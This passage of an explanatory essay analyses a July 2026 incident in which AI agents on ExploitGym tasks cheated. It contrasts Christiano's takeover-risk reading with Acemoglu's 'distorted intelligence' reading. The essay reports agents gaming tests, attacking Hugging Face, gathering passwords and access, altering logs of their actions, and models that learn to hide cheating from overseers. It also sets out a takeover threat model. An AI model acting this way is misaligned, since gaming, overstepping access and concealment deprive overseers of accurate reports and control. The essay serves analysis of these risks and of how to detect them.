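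One way to improve detection is to include tasks that have no honest solution, since any pass is then a cheat and nobody has to read the model's chain of thought to know it. ExploitGym included such tasks by accident. A model that recognises tests could still avoid cheating on them, but developers could compare how often it cheats in tests with how often it cheats in a carefully checked sample of real work. If it cheated much more often in real work, its low rate in tests would mostly be due to recognising them.

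Even a true rate of 0.8 per cent may be too high for some uses. A company that gave the model a million tasks a day would have about 8,000 cases of gaming a day. Most might be trivial, but the July incident began when one agent left a request for help.

### Christiano's reading

In 2022 Christiano argued against Yudkowsky that researchers could learn a lot from early failures. In three lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, he treated the July incident as such a failure. He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, but he was speaking for himself. In the lecture text, which he published with Wiblin, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and nobody could stop them.

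Christiano explains that developers reward models for good results, so the models learn to seek high scores, and some learn to cheat. When developers punish the cheating they notice, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. People who might discover the cheating then threaten the model's score, which gives the model a reason to keep them distracted or misinformed. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports that his main question was what would happen if the same kind of failure occurred in the AI systems of 2028.

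He thought the July incident had followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, with two important differences. The agents did not treat humans as obstacles, and they had no ambition to take full control.

Christiano said he had no mathematical model of the risk. If companies built AI as fast as they could, he thought the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip", and he hoped the real chance was much lower. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. The "high risk" of his lecture may therefore mean about 15 per cent, or more if AI's rapid progress in mathematics that October had raised his estimate.

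Cotra took a similar view of the incident. Comparing it with the reward hacks of six months earlier, she wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, one that would begin with the AI company itself. Her judgement is striking because she had read the evidence, but nobody knows how much further AI systems would have to go, or whether the remaining steps would be harder than those already taken.

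### Acemoglu's reading

In October, Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, gave a different explanation in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, published in The Korea Times. He argued that models cheat, flatter and show overconfidence because companies train them to do well on narrow measures such as user approval, engagement and test scores. He called this "distorted intelligence".

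He compared the incident to a car with an impressive engine whose steering and brakes don't work, whereas some people see a car with a mind of its own that wants to take the wheel. Companies have improved the features that are easiest to improve by adding computing power. He recommended simpler measures that are harder to game, and models that each do a narrow job. He saw no compelling evidence that well-trained and well-monitored models would escape human control.

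Acemoglu's account explains why faults as different as flattery and hacking appear in the same models, since each can raise a score. It also explains why the unsolved tasks dominated the message board. Gray Swan's results fit this account too, because developers using broadly similar technology got very different rates, which suggests that their training choices matter.

He also suspected that training a whole model for one kind of task can distort its behavior on others. Anthropic's study from the previous November supports this suspicion, because training on programming tasks led to sabotage elsewhere.

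His remedy fits the July incident less well. ExploitGym was already a narrow task with a simple measure of success, and OpenAI's version was simpler still. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they expected a stricter measure. They probably wouldn't have done so if they had known that the flag was enough, but a simple measure can be very easy to game, and they could have passed impossible tasks by submitting flags they hadn't earned. Acemoglu also described the models as a "brittle house of cards" that becomes more likely to collapse as people demand more of it. The agents made plenty of mistakes and got in each other's way, but they also worked skillfully on a shared project for several days.

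Christiano's account better explains what the agents did once they had started cheating. They collected passwords and access that might be useful later, shared them, and worked on altering the records of their actions. Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted that systems with very different goals would seek things like these as a means to their ends. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent was maximising its own score.

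But nobody has seen the most dangerous step in his account, where an AI system goes from gaming a test to seeking lasting control over people. The agents were trying to pass a test, and all the deception METR found was aimed at a scoring program that wasn't there. Moody makes a related objection to calling the agents "rogue", arguing that the word attributes human motives to software and obscures the questions that matter.

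### Where the two readings differ

Acemoglu and Christiano both trace the incident to training that rewards a measured result, and Christiano's account of how AI could take over starts with a badly chosen measure. An AI system could kill people without wanting to, just as a car without brakes can. Acemoglu thinks better measures and monitoring will probably be enough as models improve, while Christiano thinks none of the available fixes can be relied on yet.

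The evidence so far is divided. Anthropic's comparison model lost reward for cheating and didn't go on to misbehave in other ways, which supports Acemoglu's view. Baker's model learned to cheat without disclosing it, which supports Christiano's. The low rate of gaming measured for GPT-6.2 Astra could support either view, depending on whether the model games its tasks less or conceals it better.

Developers could test this by training a model on narrow tasks with carefully chosen measures, as Acemoglu recommends, and then looking for cheating using detection methods that were not used in training. Acemoglu's explanation would look much stronger if cheating stayed rare over several generations of models, while Christiano's would look much stronger if it kept returning in forms that were harder to detect.

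The two also disagree about how much time there is for such experiments. OpenAI and Hugging Face were able to stop the agents in July and repair the damage, so people can learn from this early failure, even if Yudkowsky is right that they will get only one attempt with a dangerous system. Christiano told reporters in October that incidents like this had caused "very small-scale harms", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. But he saw a real chance that within 6 to 18 months people would be dealing with systems they could not defeat. Cotra wasn't sure there would be another warning before then.
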